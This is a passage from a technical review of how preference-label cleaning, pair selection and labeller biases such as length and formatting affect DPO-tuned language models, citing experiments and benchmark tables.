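On data without a deliberate skew, the benefit nearly disappeared. Fisch and colleagues trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the answers. The five-model policy beat the DPO policy in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. Single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

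### Reversing or removing disputed pairs

Changing the loss leaves every pair in training. When a reward model contradicts an existing label, the developer can instead reverse the label or remove the pair. On a simple count, reversal is better if the model is right in more than half of the disputes, because most of the reversed labels will then be correct, while removed pairs add nothing to training.

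Yeh and Li found the opposite in a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods. Eight use GPT-4o or reward models to find doubtful labels, then reverse or remove them. The other five look for unhelpful prompts or answers that the prompt does little to explain.

Across the five ways of finding doubtful pairs that Yeh and Li tested with both treatments, removal gave the higher score in 16 of 20 comparisons. The results for reversal appeared earlier, and these are the results for removal, scored by the same separate reward model:

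| Pairs removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six public reward models contradict the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| All six contradict the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Lowest margins from reward models trained on the dataset | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| GPT-4o contradicts the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

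Removal by majority vote is the only method in the table that raised the score on every dataset. Compared with reversal by the same vote, it scored 0.28 points higher on HH-RLHF, 0.23 on UltraFeedback, 5.30 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.38 on HelpSteer2. On 65% to 77% of 200 test prompts, GPT-4o rated the policies trained after removal at least as good as those trained on the full data.

The arithmetic leaves out the pairs with poor prompts or two bad answers, which reversal keeps in training. A single judge also has to choose one answer when both are harmful, so about half of such pairs stay in the data. Yeh and Li found that six reward models tend to disagree with each other on these pairs, which makes removal more likely.

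The advantage of using several reward models seems to depend on how different they are. The method in the fourth row averages eight reward models, but all eight learned from the same dataset with different random seeds, and it did much worse than the method that uses six models from different developers. The benchmark doesn't include a method that uses just one public reward model, so its results can't separate the effect of the number of models from the effect of their type.

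Some of the scores look unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models dispute halved the score, but removing the pairs that most of them dispute, which include all of the first group, raised it by a third. A change of 0.14, such as the gain on UltraFeedback, may therefore be due to chance. The benchmark also has no test in which pairs are removed at random. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without checking any labels, raised the scores on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF by 0.72 each, so part of the gain from cleaning may come from better prompts.

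Yeh and Li repeated removal by majority vote with seven alternatives to DPO, and it raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. When they used DPO with four other base models, removal raised the score every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Removal therefore seems most useful for datasets that include safety comparisons, where pairs with two bad answers are common.

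How much to remove is less clear. Yeh and Li recommend 20% to 30%, but with their own-dataset reward models, removing 10% of UltraFeedback lowered the score from 4.11 to 3.99, and it fell steadily to 3.73 with 40% removed.

### Selection by margin and by preference variance

Selection can also remove pairs whose labels nobody disputes. Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest margins, whichever answer scored higher. To check that larger margins indicate more reliable labels, they first had GPT-4 judge each of 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

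For DPO, they measured the margin using the implicit rewards of a model already tuned on HH-RLHF, and kept the original human preference labels. Training on the top 60% of pairs gave a win rate of 73.6% against the dataset's chosen answers, compared with 66.8% for all the data and 62.2% for the best random subset. The 60% was the best of several proportions tried, which somewhat inflates its win rate.

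With pool labelling, a developer can choose the margin directly. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and paired them by their position in the distribution of scores. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs whose answers scored two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.6%. The best pairing, whose rejected answer scored two standard deviations below the mean, reached 48.2%, about three points higher than the usual pairing of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

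That is a far larger effect than Pan and colleagues found when they widened the margin and kept the chosen answers fixed. The difference may come from which answers the policy learns to avoid. If scores follow a bell curve, an answer one standard deviation above the mean scores higher than 84% of the policy's answers, so marking it as rejected teaches the policy to avoid some of its better answers.

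Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They sample five answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and calculate:

Preference variance = average of ( σ( r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ) ) − ½ )² over all pairs of sampled answers

The variance lies between 0 and 0.25. A single pair with a reward margin of 0.2 contributes 0.002, and one with a margin of 3 contributes 0.20. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has low variance because all the answers are similar, while a request for help with hacking a computer can have high variance because it can produce both refusals and instructions.

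Guo and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that the DPO gradient for a prompt is small if the preference variance computed from the policy's own implicit rewards is small. This can't be true for hard labels at the first step, because the implicit rewards and their variance are zero then but the gradient is not. The soft-label loss suggests a better justification. At the first step it weights each pair's gradient by σ(Δ) − ½, so the preference variance is the average square of that weight. With hard labels, pairs from a low-variance prompt get as much weight as any others, even though their labels are often arbitrary, so dropping the prompt removes noise.

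On UltraFeedback with its existing pairs and labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset and 24.8% before training. The comparison did not include training on a random 10%, so the gain over the full dataset could come from using less data. Guo and colleagues call the labels human, but GPT-4 produced them.

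The experiments that do include a random subset show smaller effects. Guo and colleagues used pool labelling on two sets of prompts with two models, and the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. It also beat the half with the largest gap between any two answers by 0.4 to 2.1 points in six comparisons, perhaps because a single outlying score can create a large gap but has less effect on an average over ten pairs.

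### Selection by small implicit-reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend what looks like the opposite. They take a model that has already been through DPO, calculate its implicit reward for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Their reasoning is that the gradient is weak where the policy already separates the answers, so the difficult pairs teach the most. They left the pairs and labels unchanged and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each subset. The table gives length-controlled win rates:

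| Dataset | Smallest 10% of gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The starting model scored 2.6%, so a random tenth of the data produced most of the improvement, and on Skywork it beat the full set. Careful selection added about one point. The UltraFeedback experiment by Guo and colleagues did not include a random subset, and these results make that omission more important.

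Much of the apparent conflict comes from using the word "margin" for two quantities. The reward margin measures how sure the labeller is of a preference, while the implicit margin measures how much of that preference the policy has already learned. DPO's ideal solution makes the two equal, so the most useful pair should have a large reward margin and a small implicit one. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, define a score called alignment potential, which is the size of the reward margin minus the size of the implicit margin. If the policy has no preference in either example pair, their potentials are 0.2 and 3. Once the policy has learned a margin of 3 on the second pair, that pair's potential is zero.

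Huang and colleagues deliberately ignore the signs of the margins. In one of their examples, the reward model scores a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy favours the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give 11.7, almost seven times the average, and put a bad label near the top of the list. Subtracting their sizes gives 0.7, which is below the average of 1.3. Huang and colleagues trained on the top 40% of two pool-labelled datasets and found that alignment potential beat selection by either margin alone. A drawback is that the method also discards pairs in which the policy is confidently wrong and the labeller is right.

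Some of the conflict is real, however. Like Lin and colleagues, Qi and colleagues measured the gap with another tuned model, which acts as a second labeller, rather than with the policy they were about to train, whose implicit rewards would all have been zero. Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest gaps, while Qi and colleagues kept those with the smallest. Qi and colleagues also ranked the gaps with their signs, so the most negative came first. If the selecting model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, it would have labelled every selected pair the other way.

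Data quality may explain part of the difference. In a carefully filtered dataset, a small gap can mean a subtle but correct comparison, while in HH-RLHF it often means a careless label. When Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the HH-RLHF pairs with the smallest gaps, accuracy fell below 50%. But when Qi and colleagues applied their method to HH-RLHF, their reward model scored 70.5% on RewardBench, against 68.0% for one trained on a random subset. The two tests used different selecting models and different test sets, so neither result refutes the other. Together they support the argument in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) that a pair's value depends on the model and the training set-up as well as on the data.

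Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives faster convergence from pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the policy. The policy already ranks these pairs correctly, so it may not learn much from them even if it converges quickly.

### Noisy labellers and biased labellers

If a labeller's errors are random, most of these methods help. Wrong labels cluster in pairs with small margins, so dropping those pairs or giving them less weight removes many errors and loses little information. Soft labels do this without a threshold and are a sensible default once the developer has checked the scale of the margins against human judgements. They also handle an occasional wildly wrong score better than squared error does. At the start of training, a pair's gradient weight is at most one half with soft labels,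 but with squared error it grows in proportion to the margin. For old human labels of uncertain quality, the method with the best evidence is to remove pairs that a majority of unrelated reward models label differently.

A consistent bias is different, and dropping close calls can even make its effect worse. Suppose the difference in quality between the longer and the shorter answer follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and a labeller adds a bonus of 1 to the longer answer. Hard labels then give:

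| Pairs kept | Share of all pairs | Wrong labels | Longer-chosen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 19% | 69% |
| Margin of at least 1 | 66% | 0% | 76% |
| Margin of at least 2 | 38% | 0% | 82% |

An unbiased labeller would choose the longer answer half the time in every row. The filter removes all the wrong labels here, because the bonus can only reverse a pair in which the shorter answer is better by less than 1. But a longer answer needs a smaller real advantage than a shorter one to pass the threshold. A policy trained on the remaining pairs therefore still learns that longer answers usually win, even though every label is correct. A check of label accuracy would show a clear improvement without revealing this bias.

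Selection by preference variance has the same weakness, since the length bonus alone produces large margins when a prompt's answers differ greatly in length. Selection by alignment potential may be even more vulnerable, because it favours pairs with a large margin under the labeller and little or none under the policy. That gap could come from either a quality difference or a bias that the policy has not yet learned.

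Hard labels can turn a weak bias in the reward model into a certain preference. Soft labels and distillation avoid this, but they still pass on the full bonus that the reward model gives to the feature it favours. Target margins are a poor choice with a biased reward model because they require the widest separation where the bonus has inflated the margin most. Using several reward models helps only if their biases differ. If six reward models all overrate long answers, they will outvote a correct label for a short one, and the developer will then remove the pairs that could have trained the policy to be brief. A developer who suspects a bias should therefore correct the scores before using them to select pairs.

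## Whether a labeller's length bias reaches the tuned model

The ideal DPO policy inherits all of its labeller's length bias. Real training stops well short of that ideal and uses only a few answers per prompt, so we need an experiment to measure how much of the bias the tuned model inherits.

Shinoda and colleagues compared three reward models as labellers under the same conditions: GRM (two billion parameters), FsfairX (seven billion) and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (INF). They used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five stored answers from the model to be tuned, either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Gemma-2-9B-it. Each labeller scored the five answers, and the ones it scored highest and lowest became the preference pair. They then trained each policy on its pairs with one pass of DPO, with β at 0.1.

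This is pool labelling, so the results combine the effect of a labeller's selection with the effect of its marks.

### Three labellers and six policies

The table gives the share of pairs in which each labeller chose the longer answer, and the average length, in characters, of the tuned policies' answers. Shinoda and colleagues call one of the MT-Bench figures a token count, but they define their length measure in characters.

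| Labeller | Longer-chosen share | Gemma on MT-Bench | Gemma on AlpacaEval | Llama on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 1,323 | 1,507 | 1,968 |
| FsfairX | 63.2% | 1,612 | 1,931 | 2,368 |
| GRM | 54.9% | 1,538 | 1,779 | 2,193 |
| INF | 50.8% | 1,669 | 1,919 | 2,201 |

Tuning on labels from any of the three labellers made answers longer in every test, by 16% to 26% for Gemma on MT-Bench, 18% to 28% for Gemma on AlpacaEval and 11% to 20% for Llama. FsfairX chose the longer answer most often, and on AlpacaEval both models gave their longest answers when tuned on its labels, which is consistent with the models inheriting the labeller's length bias. The results for INF don't fit that explanation. INF chose the longer answer barely more than half the time, yet Gemma tuned on its labels gave the longest answers on MT-Bench, and no model tuned on its labels gave the shortest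 answers in any test.

Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. MT-Bench has 160 answers per model and AlpacaEval has 805. If the difference in length between two policies' answers to the same question has a standard deviation of 500 characters, the standard error of the average difference is about 40 characters on MT-Bench and 18 on AlpacaEval. The 56 characters by which INF's policy exceeds FsfairX's on MT-Bench could then be chance. With Gemma, INF's policy writes longer answers than GRM's, even though INF has the more neutral share. That gap, 131 characters on MT-Bench and 140 on AlpacaEval, is too large to be chance variation between answers, although each figure comes from a single training run.

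### What the longer-chosen share leaves out

One possible explanation is that the shares describe different data. Shinoda and colleagues don't say whether they calculated them on Llama's answers, Gemma's or both. If they used only Llama's, INF may have chosen the longer Gemma answer much more than half the time. The Llama results alone fit inheritance better, since FsfairX is clearly ahead there and the other two labellers are practically tied.

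The share also counts every pair equally, however much the two answers differ in length. Suppose one labeller chooses the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs, and the two answers always differ by 200 characters. Its chosen answers are on average 53 characters longer than its rejected ones. A second labeller chooses the longer answer in only 50.8% of pairs, but by 500 characters when it does, and the shorter answer by 250 characters otherwise. Its chosen answers are on average 131 characters longer, so it gives the policy more examples of continuing where the other answer stopped. This could easily happen in practice, because a five-answer pool may contain a one-line refusal, which is far shorter than the full answer a labeller might choose over it.

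The ideal policy shows more exactly which quantity matters. For a small departure from the reference model, exp(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β, and the change in the average length L of the answers to a prompt is:

Change in average length ≈ Cov( r, L ) / β

The covariance is computed over the reference model's answers to that prompt. It depends on how much the answers differ in score and in length, whereas the longer-chosen share depends only on whether the longer answer was chosen. Hard labels discard the size of the score difference, but the size of the length difference still affects training.

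The calculation has to be done separately for each prompt, because DPO only compares answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score 64 answers to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts. When they pooled the answers to all prompts, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value. Within prompts it averaged only 0.10, and the five models ranged from −0.06 to 0.17. Much of the pooled correlation therefore arises because some prompts get answers that are both longer and higher-scoring.

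Benchmarks also disagree on whether INF is neutral on length. On RewardBench, it was right in 96.7% of pairs where the better answer was longer and 95.7% of pairs where the better answer was shorter, a far smaller gap than FsfairX's 17 points. But Shinoda and colleagues also tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the answers' style, including length and formatting. INF's accuracy was 93% when the better answer had the more appealing style and 52% when the worse one did. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for GRM and FsfairX. INF may therefore reward the elaborate style of a long answer, even though it chooses the longer of two answers only about half the time.

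### Length that comes with quality

A labeller can also make the tuned model's answers longer by correctly preferring better answers. If its score is a quality term q plus a length bonus b, the score's covariance with length L is Cov(q, L) + Cov(b, L), and only the second term is bias. The first term is positive whenever longer answers to a prompt tend to be better, for example because they include a step that the shorter ones omit.

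The win rates suggest that real quality accounts for some of the growth. Each of the six policies gained 7 to 15 points in length-controlled win rate over its starting model. FsfairX and INF made Gemma's AlpacaEval answers almost equally long, but INF's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 59.0% and FsfairX's only 55.3%. GRM's policy reached 58.8% with answers about 150 characters shorter than FsfairX's. But FsfairX's policy was slightly ahead of GRM's on the unadjusted win rate, 58.6% to 57.2%. FsfairX evidently encouraged extra length that added little quality. GPT-4 Turbo judged all these answers, so any preference besides length that it shares with the labellers still counts as quality.

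Individual answers show how hard it is to distinguish a preference for useful detail from a preference for length. When asked "Who is Larry Page?", Llama originally gave a biography in several paragraphs. After DPO with GRM's labels, it added five numbered "interesting facts" and a closing paragraph of praise. The item on the PageRank algorithm adds useful information that the original answer lacked, while the item headed "Innovative thinker" adds almost none. A labeller that prefers the new answer could be rewarding either addition.

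More labels of the same kind cannot show whether a preference for longer answers reflects quality or bias. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that comparisons have the same probabilities whether an attribute carries real reward or every labeller is equally biased towards it. If labellers differ in bias, their labels reveal the differences but not the average. Separating the average bias from quality requires outside information, such as answers that differ in length but have the same content.

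Lamparth and colleagues cite such outside measurements in which reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, so part of the correlation reflects what the answer contains. They also cite a finding that, for an uncorrected reward model, the rise levels off after about 100 tokens, as one would expect if further detail adds less. Most answers in the AlpacaEval comparison are several times that long.

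### How DPO treats long answers

The remaining suspect is DPO itself. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. The implicit reward is therefore a sum over tokens:

Implicit reward = β · Σₜ log( π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

If the policy makes every token in an answer 1% more likely than the reference model does, the implicit reward at a β of 0.1 is 0.10 for a 100-token answer and 0.30 for a 300-token answer, because it is summed over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a language model, gives this effect of length as the reason for using the average per token instead. Its β is 5, so each token in a 50-token answer has the same weight as in ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1, and each token in a 200-token answer has a quarter of that weight.

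In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the sum makes DPO favour long answers. They say it inflates a pair's implicit margin when the chosen answer is longer and deflates it when the chosen answer is shorter, and that pairs with longer chosen answers contribute more to the gradient.

In the DPO gradient, a larger margin lowers a pair's weight, so a margin inflated by length should make the pair matter less. But because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, a training step changes the probability of more tokens in a longer answer. It pushes those probabilities up if the answer was chosen and down if it was rejected, so the sum amplifies length differences in whichever direction the labels point. If the longer answer won half the time and the length gaps were the same size in both directions,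 the two effects should roughly cancel at the start of training.

To test the effect, Lu and colleagues split UltraFeedback by length, keeping its existing pairs and labels. In one set of 27,000 pairs the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, an open instruction-tuned model, on each set. Its average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the first set and 40.6 after training on the second. The second model scored only 6.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. When they changed the loss to count an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from each answer, the second model's average rose to 49.7.

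This is good evidence that the sum can do harm when lengths differ. It is weaker evidence that DPO favours long answers, because length perfectly predicted the label in this split. A policy trained on pairs where the shorter answer always wins may learn to stop early, and very short answers would fail many of the instructions in IFEval. Counting equal numbers of tokens would reduce this effect too. The published results for the two policies include benchmark scores but not answer lengths, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

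The starting model also makes a large difference. When Lu and colleagues trained on all of UltraFeedback, DPO lengthened Tulu2-13B's AlpacaEval answers by 42%, from 262 to 372 tokens. Training on the same dataset lengthened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers only from 421 to 422 tokens. The researchers attribute Llama's stability to the extensive preference training Meta had already given it. But Llama's answers grew by 11% to 20% when Shinoda and colleagues trained it on pairs of its own answers. How much DPO lengthens answers must therefore depend heavily on the starting model, the pairs or the training settings.

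### Length in the implicit reward

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human labels. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but DPO roughly doubled the length of the model's answers. They then calculated the reward that the tuned model had implicitly learned through DPO. This reward had little or no correlation with length for answers in the preference dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance for answers the model had written itself.

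Park and colleagues conclude that the preference for length arises on answers unlike those in the training data. The implicit reward fits the training pairs without relying much on length, but it extrapolates badly to answers longer than those in the dataset. This resembles a familiar failure in reinforcement learning, where a policy finds answers that the reward model overrates because the model was never trained on anything like them. DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy is by construction the best one for its own implicit reward, so an error in that reward is also an error in the policy.

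Penalising length in the loss does not remove the correlation. Park and colleagues also trained policies with such a penalty, which shortened the policies' answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined these results in 2026 and found that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward for the policy's own answers in 11 of the 12 penalised settings. They also cite an experiment with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step. When the search kept more than five partial answers, the summaries from a fixed DPO policy became extremely long. The same happened with a policy trained with PPO, so this problem isn't specific to DPO.

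However, the variance figures can be high even if the policy has no preference for length. Suppose a policy differs from its reference model only in tone. At every word, the reference model picks a formal or an informal option with equal probability, while the policy picks the formal one 60% of the time. Both stop at the same points. In the policy's own answers, the log-ratio averages +0.02 per word, because the policy usually picks words to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does. At a β of 0.1, the implicit reward averages 0.2 for an answer of 100 words and 0.6 for one of 300 words.

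In this example, length also explains 26% of the variance if the answers average 160 words with a standard deviation of 74. That share is well within the range that Lamparth and colleagues report. For answers written by the reference model, the average log-ratio is −0.02 per word, so the correlation with length is negative. A policy that changed only its tone could therefore produce a positive correlation on its own answers that disappears or reverses on answers it didn't write.

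Park and colleagues did observe a doubling in length, which this arithmetic doesn't explain. But the arithmetic does mean that the share of variance doesn't measure how strongly DPO favours longer answers. A fairer test would be to lengthen an answer without changing its content and check which version gains more probability from training.

### Training on labels and training on scores

If DPO turns even unbiased scores into a preference for length, a better labeller will not be enough to keep length bias out of the tuned model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) provides the closest test of whether DPO does this. It compares four ways of using scores from ArmoRM, a reward model that its developers trained to counteract length bias.

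DPO and SimPO received only the marks. REBEL received the margins and used the same squared error as the reward model distillation described earlier. The researchers' own method, QRPO, uses single answers instead of pairs. It first converts each answer's score into a quantile R, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher, and then minimises:

Loss = E ( R(x, y) − β log Z − β log[ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] )²

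DPO has to cancel the constant Z, but quantiles make Z easy to calculate. The quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the integral of exp(t/β) over that range, which is β(e^(1/β) − 1).

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method. Some were trained on answers already in a dataset, ranked by ArmoRM. Others were trained on newly sampled answers, paired either at random or by taking the best and worst of six, so the experiment mixes relabelling with pool labelling. To compare length, they took each method's best Llama-based policy on Magpie-Air, a dataset of answers from a stronger Llama model. They measured how far each new answer exceeded the usual length for its prompt and plotted this against the policy's implicit reward.

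Reward rose with length for DPO, even though its preference labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model that resists length bias. It rose just as steeply for SimPO, whose answers were shorter overall. REBEL and QRPO showed no such trend. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that ArmoRM's resistance to length bias lies in the size of its scores, and is lost when the scores are reduced to preference labels.

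Suppose a reward model scores the longer answer 0.1 higher in 80 out of 100 pairs and 0.4 lower in the other 20. The average margin is zero, yet the longer answer wins 80% of the hard labels. Developers who correct a reward model until its average score no longer depends on length can therefore still get heavily skewed labels from it. In this case, the share of labels that favour the longer answer would reveal the problem.

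The comparison also counts against the summed log-ratio as the main cause. The trend appeared only in the methods trained on hard labels, including SimPO, which uses a per-token average instead of a sum. REBEL and QRPO use the same sum as DPO and showed no trend.

The methods might differ in how far they moved their policies from the reference model instead of in how much they favoured length. All four plots use the implicit reward on the policies' own answers, and this reward can rise with length merely because a policy has moved away from its reference model. Hard labels encourage more movement because their loss has no finite optimum, while REBEL and QRPO have finite targets. SimPO doesn't use a reference model in training. Comparing the methods at equal divergence from the reference model would help to separate the two explanations.

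A flat trend also doesn't guarantee short answers. An unadjusted win rate well above the length-controlled one usually indicates long answers. The unadjusted rate was 12 points higher for the wordiest Llama policy that Shinoda and colleagues trained, and 8 points lower for the much terser original Gemma. In the Llama experiments on Magpie-Air, it was 6 points higher for both DPO and QRPO. On UltraFeedback, it was 16 points higher for QRPO (65.6% against 49.8%) and 5 points lower for DPO, so QRPO's answers there were probably longer.

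### Inheritance or training

The clearest evidence that DPO passes on a labeller's bias comes from an experiment in which researchers planted one. Ferrara and colleagues took existing UltraFeedback pairs and signed every answer with a name, regardless of its quality. Simulated annotators with a built-in preference for certain kinds of name then labelled these fixed pairs. The preference was strong enough to decide about 73% of the comparisons between otherwise equal answers. The policy used the kinds of name equally often before DPO, but used the favoured kind 96% of the time afterwards. This preference could only have come from the labels, and training made it considerably stronger.

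The best evidence on length from fixed pairs comes from Geng and colleagues, who got answers about 200 characters longer with GPT-4o's labels than with labels from a rule based on model size. Interventions on the labeller also suggest that its length bias reaches the tuned model. Policies wrote shorter answers when Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the scores before pairing, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports better length control from DPO with a debiased reward model.

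Meng and colleagues used the same Llama model, prompts and pairing method, though their training settings differed somewhat. DPO shortened the answers by 2% with PairRM's labels and lengthened them by 4% with ArmoRM's. Together with the three labellers above, that makes five reward models with effects between −2% and +20%. If DPO tends to lengthen this model's answers regardless of the labels, that tendency would have to be weak for PairRM's labels to cancel it.

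Other results are hard to explain by inheritance of the labeller's bias alone. Training on the same UltraFeedback labels lengthened one model's answers by 42% but left the length of another's unchanged. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with ArmoRM's labels, answers became longer under DPO but shorter under SimPO. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* tested a length penalty on the labelling score over several rounds of DPO, and the average length fell only from 1,709 to 1,689, although a heavier penalty might have reduced it more.

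The labels probably largely determine the direction of the change, while the loss, the starting model and the training settings determine its size. A weak bias in the labels can then become a strong one in the policy, as happened with the planted preference. This would also explain why the share of pairs in which the longer response was chosen predicts the final length so poorly.

The three-labeller experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of the added length is specific to FsfairX. On AlpacaEval, FsfairX's labels added 400 characters to Llama's answers and 424 to Gemma's. GRM's labels had the smallest effect on both models, adding 225 and 272. So at least a third of the growth under FsfairX's labels, and nearly half with Llama, is specific to FsfairX. The rest also appears with GRM and could come from better content, a bias that the labellers share, or DPO. These experiments can't separate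 those causes.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the labeller's length bias by relabelling one fixed set of pairs several times. The researchers would first score each answer using quality judgements that don't depend on length, such as whether an answer to a factual question is correct. They would then add a fixed bonus per extra word, using a different negative, zero or positive value for each set of labels, and train policies on each set with the same settings and several random seeds. The slope of the policies' answer length against the bonus would directly measure how strongly they inherit the bias. Fisch and colleagues came close to this when they varied the share of TL;DR pairs in which the longer summary was chosen, but they selected different pairs to do so, which also changed the texts that the policy trained on.

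Any growth in length at a bonus of zero would come from quality or from training. To find out which, the researchers could reuse the signatures, assigning two of them at random within each pair and always labelling the answer with one particular signature as chosen. These labels would move the policy away from its reference model but contain no information about length or quality. If the answers still became longer, DPO itself would be the cause, and repeating the run with REBEL's squared error would show whether the hard labels were responsible.

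## Formatting, values and other biases a labeller can pass on

Length is only one of the features that can sway a labeller. A reward model may also favour bold text, agreement with the user or particular values. For such a bias to reach the tuned model, the labeller must have it, it must change which answers win, and DPO must learn it from the resulting labels. Researchers have followed formatting through all three steps, but the evidence for most other biases stops at the labeller:

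| Bias | In the labeller | In the labels | In a DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text and lists | Yes | Yes | Yes, by varying amounts |
| Exclamation marks | Depends on the labeller | Depends on the labeller | Uneven |
| Agreement with the user's mistakes | Yes | In human labels | Conflicting results |
| Dislike of hedged answers | Yes | Not measured | Not tested |
| Values from the base model | Yes | Not measured | Not tested |

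### Formats that labellers favour

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained a particular format and removed only that format, which gave them 200 pairs of otherwise identical answers for each one. An unbiased labeller would choose the formatted version half the time. These are the results for four labellers, with a tie counting as half a win:

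| Labeller | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

With 200 pairs, a result between about 43% and 57% could be chance. All four labellers favour bold text, but GPT-4 Turbo favours emojis and exclamation marks, while FsfairX and OffsetBias favour responses without them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, favours lists more than FsfairX does.

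Even a tiny bonus for bold text decides a pair with identical content, so a win rate of 98% doesn't mean that the bonus is large. But Zhang and colleagues give examples where formatting outweighed a difference in content. In one, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two solutions to a trigonometry problem, but switched to the other once it had bold text.

People also tend to choose formatted answers. In a set of Chatbot Arena votes, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing answers contained bold text. The gap was much wider in AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, where 42.8% of winning answers and 16.8% of losing answers did. Better models may use more formatting, so these figures are weaker evidence of bias than the edited pairs.

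### Planting a format bias

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model picks up such a preference. They removed the formatted answers from a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers were the same except that the chosen one had the format. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of bold pairs raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

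So few pairs could have this effect because only the format explained their labels, and no formatted answer lost in any of the other pairs. Ordinary data includes formatted answers that lost, so a few hundred such pairs would probably do less damage there.

Zhang and colleagues next used their reward models for pool labelling, with five answers per prompt. They first tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used bold text and lists often. DPO made it use both more with every reward model, including the baseline, so the planted pairs were not the only cause. But the reward model with extra bold pairs produced a stronger bias towards bold text.

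They then turned to a plainer Llama-3-8B model that had not yet had any preference training. Its labeller was a reward model with both biases planted:

| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO on one fixed set of pairs | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO in three rounds on fresh answers | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
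| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the planted pairs, because there was no matching run with an unbiased reward model. Frequent bold text evidently doesn't require a planted bias, since an earlier public model used it in 41.5% of its answers. That model was tuned from the same starting point in several rounds of DPO, with a reward model trained on more data.

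### Why repeated rounds amplify a format

Both DPO runs used 60,000 prompts. The fixed run sampled all its answers from the starting model, while the other run sampled new answers from the current policy for each batch of 20,000 prompts. After its first batch, the other run's policy was already about as biased as the fixed run's final policy, so tripling the number of pairs from the starting model added little bias.

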